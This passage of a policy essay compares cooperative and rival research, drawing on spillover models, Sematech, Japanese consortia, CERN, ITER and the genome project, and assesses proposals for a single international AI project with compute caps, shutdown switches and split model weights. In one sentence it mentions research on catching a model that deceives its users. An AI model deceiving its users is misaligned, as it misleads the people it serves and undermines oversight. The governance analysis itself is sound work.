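- Cooperating: *x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²]

When *a* − *A* = 10, *b* = 1 and γ = 2, a spillover of 0.2 leads rivals to do 18/6.84 = 2.6 units of research each, and cooperating firms to do 12/7.56 = 1.6 each. With a spillover of 0.8, rivals each do 12/6.84 = 1.8 units, and cooperating firms each do 18/5.76 = 3.1.

| Spillover and arrangement | Research per firm | Total output | Profit per firm |
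|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, rivals | 2.6 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| 0.2, cooperating | 1.6 | 7.9 | 13.2 |
| 0.8, rivals | 1.8 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
| 0.8, cooperating | 3.1 | 10.4 | 17.4 |

The firms earn more by cooperating in both cases. With a small spillover, they do so by cutting research and selling less at a higher price. So companies' enthusiasm for a joint project is not evidence that it will speed up progress.

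If the firms also cooperate in sales, research at a spillover of 0.8 rises further, to 3.8, because they keep more of the gains. But output falls to 8.4, which is less than under full rivalry. Customers do best when firms share research and still fight over sales. (Competition law treats the two kinds of agreement differently for much the same reason.)

### Agreeing on budgets and opening the laboratory

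In this calculation the firms agree on how much research to do, but they keep separate laboratories and the spillover doesn't change. A common laboratory could also change the spillover. In their 1990 erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin noted that β would be 1 if the firms communicated perfectly, for example through integrated laboratories. They also expected larger spillovers from generic research than from work on specific applications.

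With β = 1, research in the example rises to 4 units per firm if the firms set their budgets together, even if hardly anything leaked between them before. It drops to 1.4 if each firm chooses its own contribution, because each can use what the other pays for. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, describe a similar pattern across later models, in which joint ventures with agreed funding produce the most effective research and those with voluntary contributions produce the least.

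A shared laboratory can therefore outperform rivalry at any level of spillover, as long as members pay their share and hand over what they know. Sharing that knowledge is a lot to ask of firms with valuable secrets. The model also includes only two firms, and it leaves out any prize for being first and any uncertainty about what research will find. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their analysis "very partial".

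### Sematech

In 1987, as Japanese chipmakers were overtaking American ones, 14 U.S. firms formed Sematech, a consortium for research on how to manufacture chips. The Defense Department paid nearly half of its budget of about $200 million a year. Members contributed 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and sent engineers to a common site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. Sematech did not design or sell chips, and its members still competed over the chips they made with the better tools they shared.

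Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether Sematech raised its members' research spending by committing them to research that benefits everybody, or lowered it by sparing them duplicate work. They had data on 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, including 6 of the 14 members. Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterward, but other firms' rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. After adjusting for differences between firms and years, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4% of sales. This was about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

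Firms can spend less without slowing progress. If 14 firms test a machine once together instead of each testing it separately, they spend less and learn just as much. Irwin and Klenow favored this explanation, but their estimates of the effect on productivity were too imprecise to show whether progress sped up or slowed. Intel reportedly believed that its Sematech membership, at about $17 million a year, had saved it $200–300 million. Three other members had left by 1993, complaining that Sematech was giving money to equipment makers instead of developing manufacturing processes.

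Flamm and Wang rechecked the data and found serious problems. Twelve of the 71 firms didn't make or design chips, and the published article had swapped the results for two measures of research spending. After they added 46 firms and five more years of data, members still appeared to spend somewhat less on research, but the margins of error were too wide to tell how much less. They gave more weight to the fact that members kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before.

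Sematech was probably worth the money to most of its members. But it is weak evidence that cooperation can replace rivalry, because the members kept competing and did most of their research on their own.

### Japan's consortia

Sematech was partly a response to Japan, where the government had long brought rival firms together for research. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. They compared how many patents members took out in each consortium's field before, during and after it with the numbers for similar firms that had not joined. Simple comparisons suggested large gains, but when they allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gain shrank to about 5%, measured in American patents. Japanese firms tended to seek these only for their more promising ideas.

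Branstetter and Sakakibara's earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), found that firms that joined consortia often spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because they learned from each other. This is the opposite of the Sematech result on spending, but it matches what the two-firm model predicts when spillovers are large.

The later study also found that consortia did better when the research was basic and when members worked on similar technologies, and so had more to learn from each other. It found weaker evidence that consortia did worse when members sold competing products. Bigger budgets seemed to make little difference, which may mean that a consortium's design matters more than its funding, or only that the budget data were poor.

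Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that consortium ownership of patents led firms to hold back useful discoveries until they could own them. Until 1990, many patents from the joint work went to the consortium instead of the firm that made the discovery. Members' lead over outsiders in patenting began to shrink around the sixth year, as many consortia were ending, and then jumped.

By these standards, frontier AI companies would be only partly suited to a research consortium. They work on very similar technology, which is promising, but they sell competing products. A model by Sakakibara also suggests that firms learn more when their partners come from other industries, and a consortium of only AI companies would have no such partners.

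### How much leaks between AI companies

Nobody has a reliable figure for the spillover between frontier AI companies, but some of the channels are easy to see.

Knowledge spreads between companies through published papers. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, the design that OpenAI used for its GPT models and nearly every other developer used for its own language models. Staff also carry knowledge with them when they move. By 2023, all eight of the Google researchers had left the company, several of them to found AI companies. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce clauses that bar people from joining a competitor.

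Products also reveal knowledge to rivals. A developer can train its own model on a rival model's answers, which is called distillation, and gain some of that model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this in January 2025. Even without distillation, a product shows rivals what is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and published its method.

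Cases like these suggest a spillover well above one half for general ideas. But companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how it was trained. Computing power doesn't spill over to rivals, and the many small tricks that make a large training run work do so only when someone who knows them changes jobs.

Timing also matters. In the two-firm model, a rival gets its share of the gains before either firm sells anything. In AI, a rival may get nearly all the gains, but four months late. If the leader earns most of the money in those four months, or uses them to build the next model, the spillover that matters to it could be far below one half, even though the idea eventually reaches everyone. Recursive self-improvement would lower it further.

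I suspect the spillover is large for basic ideas and small for the expensive work of turning them into a leading model. If so, joint budgets would increase basic research and reduce the later work, where most of the rivalry is. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do joint and separate research in parallel. In the model, the two reinforce each other, and the joint share lies between 20% and 80% and rises with the spillover.

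The economists count more research as a gain, but someone who wants to control the pace of AI would worry about a joint project that speeds up capabilities and might welcome one that slows them down.

### Why safety research is easier to share

In the two-firm model, cooperation reduces research when a rival's success hurts a firm more than it helps. This is often true of research on capabilities, since a better rival takes customers. But a developer usually benefits when its rivals also have techniques for preventing disasters, because a catastrophe or public backlash caused by one developer's model hurts them all.

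Suppose a safety project costs 10 and reduces the expected loss from disasters by 6 for each of four companies. No company will pay for it alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 6. Together they gain 24, and if they split the cost, each pays 2.5. Rivalry produces too little of this research whatever the size of the spillover, so companies lose little competitive effort by doing it jointly.

Each company would still like the other three to pay, so voluntary contributions would probably bring in too little money, and a fixed fee like Sematech's 1% of sales would work better. Publicly funded projects avoid this problem because governments pay.

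Deciding what counts as safety research is harder. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly from researchers who wanted AI to do what people intend. It then helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. A company that expects a technique to be that valuable will keep it secret, even if it is called safety research. Sharing should be easiest for work that rivals can't sell, such as tests for dangerous behavior, methods for catching a model that deceives its users, and reports of accidents. But a company may still hesitate to share results that show its own model did badly.

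## Shared projects in science and engineering: CERN, ITER and the human genome

Sematech's members pooled a small part of their research and did the rest alone. Governments have gone much further in a few scientific projects, jointly funding all of the work and agreeing in advance to share the results. Three of the best known are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France; and the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Only the genome project finished ahead of its original schedule, after a private company had started competing with it. ITER, which had no serious rival for most of its history, is about 18 years late.

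### CERN's money and results

CERN builds accelerators, machines that smash particles together so that physicists can study the debris. Its member states pay cash into a common budget, each according to its national income. CERN updates their shares using recent income and exchange-rate figures, following the method in its *2011 Budget* (2010). In 2026, Germany's share is 20.4%, France's is 13.0%, and Estonia's is 0.17%, or about 2 million Swiss francs out of 1.2 billion.

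Because of the formula, governments don't have to bargain every year over who pays what, and no single country can block the result. The 2011 shares needed approval from two thirds of the member states and, at the committee stage, from states that together paid at least 51% of the budget.

CERN decides what it needs and orders most of it from industry, and a country's payment isn't tied to any particular piece of the machine. Governments still watch how many of the orders go to their own firms. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* measures this by dividing a country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget. A country that pays 4% of the budget and wins 3% of the contracts scores 0.75. Any score below 1 counts as "poorly balanced", and CERN's purchasing rules then give that country's firms some advantage in bidding.

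CERN's founding convention of 1953 rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its findings. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, and the laboratory gave it away in 1993, when it could not have known how valuable the Web would become.

CERN has kept to its plans fairly well, but not perfectly. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider, a ring-shaped accelerator 27 kilometers around, in 1994. A 2001 review found that the accelerator would cost about 18% more than its budget of 2.6 billion francs, and the starting date slipped from 2005 to 2008. Nine days after the first beam, a faulty electrical connection badly damaged part of the ring and shut down the machine for 14 months.

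The common budget also makes small shortfalls easy to cover. The CERN Council (2026) waived Ukraine's entire payment for the year because of the war, and the member states raised their own payments proportionally to cover it. The United States is not a member, so no formula sets its contribution. Science|Business' *Trump budget cuts hit CERN and other global science partnerships* describes a proposal to cut American support for the collider from $20.5 million in 2024 to $12 million in 2026.

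### Two rival experiments on one ring

Physicists at CERN badly want to be first to make a discovery, even though they have nothing to sell. The laboratory makes use of this by having two large experiments, ATLAS and CMS, look for the same things. Each has about 3,000 scientists and its own detector at a separate point on the collider ring. The two teams chose different magnet designs, wrote their own software and kept their unpublished results from each other.

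In Loury's patent race, a second laboratory that finds the same drug has largely wasted its money, but a second detector at CERN is worth paying for because it lets another team check the first team's discoveries. No other accelerator reaches the same energies, so the check can't be done elsewhere.

The main goal was to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964. On 4 July 2012, both teams announced a new particle, ATLAS at a mass of about 126 gigaelectronvolts and CMS at about 125. Each had a signal of about five standard deviations, the threshold at which physicists claim a discovery. If there were no new particle, random noise would produce a signal that large about once in 3.5 million tries. Because the teams had worked separately, their close agreement on the mass was more convincing than either result alone.

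But rival teams can agree and still be wrong. In December 2015, both teams saw a weaker bump at around 750 gigaelectronvolts, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it. The bump was a coincidence, and it vanished from both experiments by the following August as they collected more data. Both detectors also depend on the same accelerator, so a shared error could make their results agree.

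Teams in this rivalry have less to gain from carelessness than teams in the AI race. CERN's operators run the accelerator for both experiments, so neither team can get ahead by pushing the machine beyond its limits. A team can cut corners only in its analysis, where the other team is likely to expose it. The losing team also loses little, so enmity, in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, is low. Had CMS been six months behind, its members would still have had a working detector, a budget and years of discoveries to look for. The Nobel Prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists rather than to either team.

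CERN also had an outside rival. Fermilab, near Chicago, searched for the Higgs boson with an older accelerator until it shut the machine down in September 2011. CERN's progress therefore involved rivalry, and it shows that rivals can share the expensive and dangerous equipment while still competing over what they do with it. An AI project modeled on CERN could have two teams check each other's results, but it would be harder to keep the dangerous work away from those teams, since in AI the research itself may be the dangerous part.

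### ITER and payment in components

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, could work on an industrial scale. Its target is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Europe pays 45.6% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States pay 9.1% each, according to ITER. Every member gets all the scientific results and the right to all the intellectual property.

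ITER's members deliver nine tenths of their contributions as components, systems or buildings instead of cash. Each has an agency, with its own staff and budget, that orders the parts from the member's own industry. Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* mentions the advantage that contributions in kind don't depend on exchange rates. The bigger attraction is that governments spend the money at home and their firms learn how to build a fusion reactor.

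The firms did learn. ITER's strongest magnets need wire made from a compound of niobium and tin, and the whole world produced only about 15 tonnes of it a year when ITER needed several hundred. As Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, recounts, nine suppliers working for six members made almost 700 tonnes in about eight years, reaching 100 tonnes a year at the peak. Europe built ten of the largest D-shaped magnets and Japan nine, although one company could have learned from its early mistakes and built all 19. (Barabaschi is ITER's director-general, so he has an interest in presenting this as a success, but the wire exists and the magnets are finished.)

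Dividing the work like this also makes delays more likely, because one part that is late or doesn't fit holds up the others. For example, the parts that take the heat at the bottom of the reactor come from Japan, Europe and Russia, go to China for assembly, and are then shipped to France.

The members' incentives make this worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a month's delay costs the whole project €30 million, and a member that pays 9.1% of the project's costs could avoid it by spending €10 million on extra shifts. The members together would be €20 million better off, but that member's own share of the cost of delay is only about €2.7 million, so it saves money by being late. ITER's managers can't easily solve this by finding another supplier, because the supplier is a government agency and the part is that government's contribution.

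ITER had problems with its vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fuel. Europe and Korea make the vessel's nine sections. Several arrived with edges that were the wrong shape for welding, and the cooling pipes on the surrounding heat shields had cracked. ITER had to build up the edges with new metal, machine them again and replace the pipes. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the delays to the pandemic, parts that were harder to make than expected, poor quality control and optimistic planning.

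They don't blame payment in kind, and it can't be the whole explanation, because universities and institutes around the world also supplied much of ATLAS and CMS as finished parts. But those institutes wanted to use the detectors for their own research, and one late layer of a detector didn't hold up a nuclear license.

### How late, and how much over budget

When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2016. They have since replaced that plan three times. Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER remains on track* gives the dates from the 2010 plan. Full-fuel operation uses deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen a power plant would use.

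| Plan | First plasma | Operation with full fuel | Rough cost of construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 | €13 billion |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | €18–22 billion |
| 2024 | Dropped; research starts in 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more |

Under the current plan, ITER will reach its main target, ten times as much fusion power as heating power, in 2044.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the 2024 plan, because the first plasma in the 2016 plan would have been a brief test with years of assembly still to follow. Barabaschi called it "really rather symbolic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The latest delay to operation with full fuel, which matters more, is four years. Still, the project spent years working toward a milestone that its own managers later judged to have little scientific value, which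 can happen when a deadline exists mainly to reassure governments.

The costs in the table are rough because ITER has no exact total. In 2001, its designers estimated that construction would cost about €5.9 billion in 2008 prices. But ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001) warned that the total would depend greatly on how the members divided the components. Members promise components rather than money, and they bear any overruns. Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE’s cost estimate of fusion project* reports that they also price their components differently and don't give ITER the figures. So in 2018 the US Department of Energy could put the total at $65 billion by scaling up from the American share, while ITER insisted on a figure about a third as large.

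The best evidence of cost growth is therefore what one member expects to pay. In 2001, Europe's share was estimated at €2.7 billion. By October 2025, the European Court of Auditors put it at €25.8 billion, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026). The two estimates use different prices and cover different years, so they don't show that the cost has risen almost tenfold, but the increase is large whichever prices are used.

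ITER has done much better under the 2024 plan. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that its engineers installed the sixth of the nine sections of the reactor's core in July 2026, almost six months early. Assembling and installing one section took 18 months in 2021 and 6.5 months in 2025. So a project with this shared structure won't necessarily keep running late.

But seven governments still control the money, and each can change its mind. The United States cut its yearly payment by about half in 2017 and 2018, according to *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts* (2017). For 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* proposed another reduction while officials reassessed what ITER was for. In June 2026, the ITER Council told managers to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of annual income, because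 several members expected to pay less cash. The managers put off work on about 20 systems and started cutting staff. These details come from a protest by European staff unions, Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026). ITER (2026), the press release from the same meeting, praised the project's progress and left out the shortfall. CERN's other members covered Ukraine's missing payment, but ITER's members did not cover this shortfall, which was far larger.

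Political quarrels have done less damage. Russia has kept its role in ITER despite European sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports. Russia makes parts the reactor needs, so expelling it would hurt the other members.

### Private fusion companies

For most of ITER's history, nobody else was trying to build a reactor that could overtake it, but private companies now are. They raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that about 70% of the 56 firms in an industry survey expected the first commercial fusion plant to deliver electricity by the 2030s. One private company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems in Massachusetts, says its SPARC reactor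 is about 75% complete.

If SPARC works, a company founded in 2018 will have produced more fusion power than it uses to heat the plasma, years before ITER does. But no private company had reached that point by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026). Fusion companies all give investors optimistic dates, and ITER's promises were optimistic too.

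The companies also had advantages unrelated to rivalry. SPARC's magnets use a newer superconductor that makes a much smaller reactor possible. It wasn't available in the necessary quantities when ITER's members settled the design and began dividing up the parts. ITER can still change its design, but slowly. When it replaced beryllium with tungsten on the reactor's inner wall in 2024, suppliers had already made more than half of the blocks that support the wall panels, so engineers had to adapt every type of panel to fit them.

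Private fusion companies also build on knowledge from public projects. ITER shares its knowledge with them, and the suppliers that learned to make its magnets and vessel parts can sell to others. Since the companies don't pay for much of this, their speed and low costs are partly due to ITER. Nobody can show what they could have done without 40 years of public fusion research, so a fair comparison with ITER isn't possible.

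### The human genome and the Bermuda rules

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to sequence the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. The US government paid most of the cost through the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for about a third of the sequencing, and laboratories in France, Germany, Japan and China also took part. The participating laboratories divided the work by chromosome or region so that no two would sequence the same stretch.

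Geneticists had reasons to keep data to themselves. Locating the gene for a disease could make a career, and a laboratory that withheld its data for a few months had a head start on everyone else. A 1991 rule required American laboratories to release data within six months, according to NHGRI (2003), the policy statement of the National Human Genome Research Institute, which paid for much of the work. In February 1996, the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to a much stricter rule: laboratories would put any assembled stretch longer than one or two thousand letters into a public database within a day, before publishing anything about it. A second meeting in 1997 confirmed the principle, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*.

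The Bermuda rules had practical uses. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces them to researchers who studied a tiny worm and had found that daily sharing helped them coordinate their work and control its quality. Everyone could see who was doing what and who was falling behind. The rules were also easy to check, because a laboratory that had promised to sequence a chromosome couldn't hide that it had deposited nothing for a month. Once a sequence was public, it was also harder to patent.

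Funders of the Human Genome Project could adjust their funding based on the progress they saw. In 1999, the US National Human Genome Research Institute concentrated its money on the three university centers it thought could sequence fastest. ITER has no comparable power over a member that delivers late.

### Celera joins the race

In May 1998, the geneticist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. It planned to break the whole genome into small fragments, read them all and use computers to assemble them. The public project first mapped large pieces and then sequenced each one, which was slower but made mistakes easier to find. Celera planned to sell access to its data, mainly to drug companies.

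Celera could also use the public data, because the Bermuda rules let it download its rivals' latest findings every day without owing them anything in return. The openness meant for the project's members now also helped a competitor. The spillover was 1 from the public project to Celera and close to 0 in the other direction.

The Wellcome Trust increased its funding for the public project within days. In the autumn, the project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999, it moved the draft date up to the spring of 2000. Both sides announced drafts at the White House in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence finished in April 2003, more than two years ahead of the original plan and slightly under budget.

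Rivalry with Celera clearly affected the public project's schedule, since officials changed it within months of Celera's announcement. But the project was also about to expand from pilot studies to full production, and the company that backed Celera sold its new, faster sequencing machines to the public laboratories, which would presumably have bought them even without the race. It is unclear how many of the two years gained came from the race and how many from the machines.

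The race also led the public project to produce a quick draft first, with about 150,000 gaps, and spend the next three years reducing them to fewer than 400. Other researchers filled in the last 8% of the genome, which was hard to read, only in 2022. Having a draft two years earlier was useful to people looking for disease genes, but its date exaggerates how much the race sped up the finished genome.

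### What Celera's rights did to later research

Celera restricted access to its data on a gene only until the public project had sequenced the same gene, which took up to two years. All the genes were free to use by 2003, but some had been free from the start, while others had spent a year or two under Celera's terms. This difference let the economist Heidi Williams measure the effects of such restrictions by comparing how much research and how many products, such as genetic tests, each group of genes led to.

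Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera's intellectual property rights reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. The effect lasted after the rights ended. One plausible reason is that researchers who had started work on a gene not covered by them stayed with it, because each discovery about a gene makes the next one easier.

Celera may have chosen different genes, perhaps less interesting ones, so Williams also used the dates on which individual genes became public. A gene's usefulness to medicine doesn't change on the day its legal status does. A later study by Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on genes had, on average, no comparable effect, so the 20 to 30% reduction is not a general effect of property rights. Patents require the owner to publish the invention, whereas Celera's contracts restricted who could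 see the data and pass it on.

The result also doesn't mean that Celera slowed genetics overall. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that had always been public. Suppose Celera sold access to a gene from 2001, the public project, racing Celera, made it free in 2003, and without Celera nobody would have sequenced it until 2004. Researchers would be worse off than if the gene had been free in 2001, but better off than if they had waited until 2004. Williams could measure only the first difference, because nobody knows when the public project would have reached each gene without a rival.

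A rival to a shared project may speed up the first discovery, but restrictions on the rival's results may slow later research. The genome project got much of the benefit of rivalry without lasting restrictions because it kept going and made the genes Celera had sequenced freely available. If the public laboratories had given up in 1998, as some people suggested, Celera's rights to those genes would have lasted longer.

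### Commercial value, rivals and control of the money

None of the three projects produced anything with much direct military value. CERN studies particles that exist for a tiny fraction of a second. In 1958, governments declassified the kind of fusion research that ITER does, after it had turned out to be very hard and of little use for weapons. That made it easy for the United States, Russia and China to share the results of one reactor. In 1946, when the bomb already existed, governments debated shared control of atomic energy but couldn't agree.

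Commercial value was also distant at first, and private rivals appeared as it came closer. Investors backed Celera when drug companies were willing to pay for gene data, and they put billions into fusion when new magnets made a power plant look possible. A shared project that succeeds may therefore create the rivals it was supposed to replace. Frontier AI, by contrast, already has products on sale, interest from armies and several rivals in the lead.

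The genome project is the best evidence that a rival speeds up work, and ITER's long delays without one are consistent with that. But control of the budget could explain the differences equally well. CERN's managers have a single budget, and the genome project's main funders could move money to faster laboratories, while ITER's managers wait for parts from seven governments. Three projects are too few to tell whether ITER needed a rival, a common budget or an easier problem than fusion.

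The choice of cases can also skew the comparison. People remember CERN because it worked, and ITER because it is enormous. They overlook shared projects that governments discussed but never started, and most of the national projects that failed. In 1993, the US Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a mostly American accelerator that would have been larger than CERN's, after spending about $2 billion on it. Anyone who compared it with CERN and left out ITER would conclude that big machines get built because countries share them.

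Changes within one project are better evidence than comparisons between projects, because the science and most of the people stay the same. The public genome laboratories' response to Celera is therefore stronger evidence than the contrast between the genome project and fusion. But Celera and new sequencing machines arrived in the same year, so the effects of competition and better equipment are hard to separate.

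## Proposals for a single international AI project

Proposals to build advanced AI jointly are often called a "CERN for AI", but they differ in purpose. Some people want a public research center that works alongside companies, while others want a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced models. CERN itself has no such monopoly, since any country may build a bigger accelerator. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage points out that his own definition of the term leaves most of the design open, including which countries take part, what companies get for joining, and whether governments start from scratch or build on the existing industry.

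### Europe's plans and Europe's money

Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a research center that would give leading researchers ample resources and the freedom to choose their work, with the aim of making AI that people can trust. The Belgian think tank's first report, International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, argued that competing in large general-purpose models costs more than any single European government or company can afford. Pataki and Reddel, two of its researchers, put the cost at €30–35 billion. American and Chinese companies would continue as before, so this kind of center would add a competitor to the race.

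European officials have adopted the idea, but with much less money. The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in July 2024 to pool resources in a European AI Research Council. In 2025 the Commission announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research part of the Centre's own plan if the Commission designs it well. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* is more critical and calls for a real pan-European research center.

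On 2 December 2026, seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). They will combine public computing power and private investment in one laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and says the laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027.

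The two larger European programs do not create a common laboratory. In July 2026 the Commission offered €10 billion to firms that build seven "gigafactories", data centers with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was firm at that point (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). In September, 19 countries started a project that is meant to steer over €10 billion into industrial AI (Krempl, 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*).

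None of this money is meant to end the race. At the close of the Paris conference in December, President Macron said of Europeans that "we want to win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*).

### A laboratory with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Countries would sign a treaty to make cloud companies refuse training runs above that limit, and they would stop selling AI chips to countries that don't sign or that break the treaty.

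The consortium would begin with systems about as capable as the best models of 2023 and look for versions that people can understand and keep within limits. It would move to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. If it couldn't prove that, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and have no internet connection. Researchers would see only their own part of the work, risk prison for leaking secrets, and promise not to work on similar AI after leaving.

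Any country could join and share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first of these to be scientific results such as new medicines. Only vetted researchers would have access to the most advanced work. The proposal does not specify voting rules or a budget, and it does not address whether governments would agree to the ban. *Taking control* (2023) includes the same consortium in a wider plan, in which a global cap on computing power would let the consortium do its research without a race.

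A limit on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations, the figure Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, and a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ to train. If the computing needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, developers could train that model within the limit in a little over two years. Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the limit over time, but each reduction would require monitoring more ordinary data centers.

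### How Intelsat divided the votes

Unlike physics, advanced AI has great commercial value, so *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the satellite telephone network Intelsat as its model instead. The paper comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite network.

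Members invested capital, paid for their use of the system, and received a return. Negotiators estimated each country's expected use from its international telephone traffic, and this estimate set the country's share of both the investment and the votes. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, enough to win any ordinary vote alone.

Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the Americans also needed some European votes. But if the members couldn't agree on a budget, a contract or a launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. The votes of those three countries were then enough, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

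An American company, Comsat, managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first satellite went up in 1965, eight months after the agreement, and the network reached every continent in 1969. The Americans got this speed by promising to renegotiate the terms later. From 1973, new terms capped their votes at 40% and took the management away from Comsat in stages.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a design for an AI project on this history. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agree to stop training frontier models would together receive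 10% without joining. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

A simple majority would settle most matters, so the American government could decide them alone. Releasing a model or changing the values it is trained to follow would require two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the work, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half of its data centers would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down all the data centers. Each founder would hold one encrypted part of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Countries that gave up frontier training would get cheap but restricted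 use of the models, and those that refused would lose all trade in AI products.

A joint project is not necessarily slow. Forethought accepts that the larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but considers this an acceptable tradeoff for a lead big enough to let the project pause at dangerous moments.

### What one project would fix

If all the companies in a country worked on one project, none of them could gain on a domestic rival by cutting safety. Safety researchers who now keep secrets from one another could examine the same models and learn from the same failures.

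With a single project, inspectors would have one developer to examine instead of half a dozen, with one set of records. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because if a treaty bans frontier training everywhere else, somebody still has to check for violations.

Governments would also need a reason to join. Forethought thinks the United States might want to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies have some leverage, because a Dutch company, ASML, makes machines that advanced chip factories need. But Forethought concedes that many of the threats it lists, such as cutting off those machines, seem unlikely unless political leaders come to believe AGI is close.

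### Objections and replies

A single project concentrates power. Whoever controls it might control everyone else, and there would be no competing laboratory to turn to. Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than any one country, because each member fears the others and will insist on safeguards like the shutdown switches. This is a good argument against a purely American project, but a weaker one against leaving AI to several regulated companies, and Forethought lists concentration of power as a drawback in that comparison. The switches are also less reassuring in data centers on American soil, where American soldiers could disconnect them. The safeguards do little for countries outside the coalition, because they are designed to protect members from each other.

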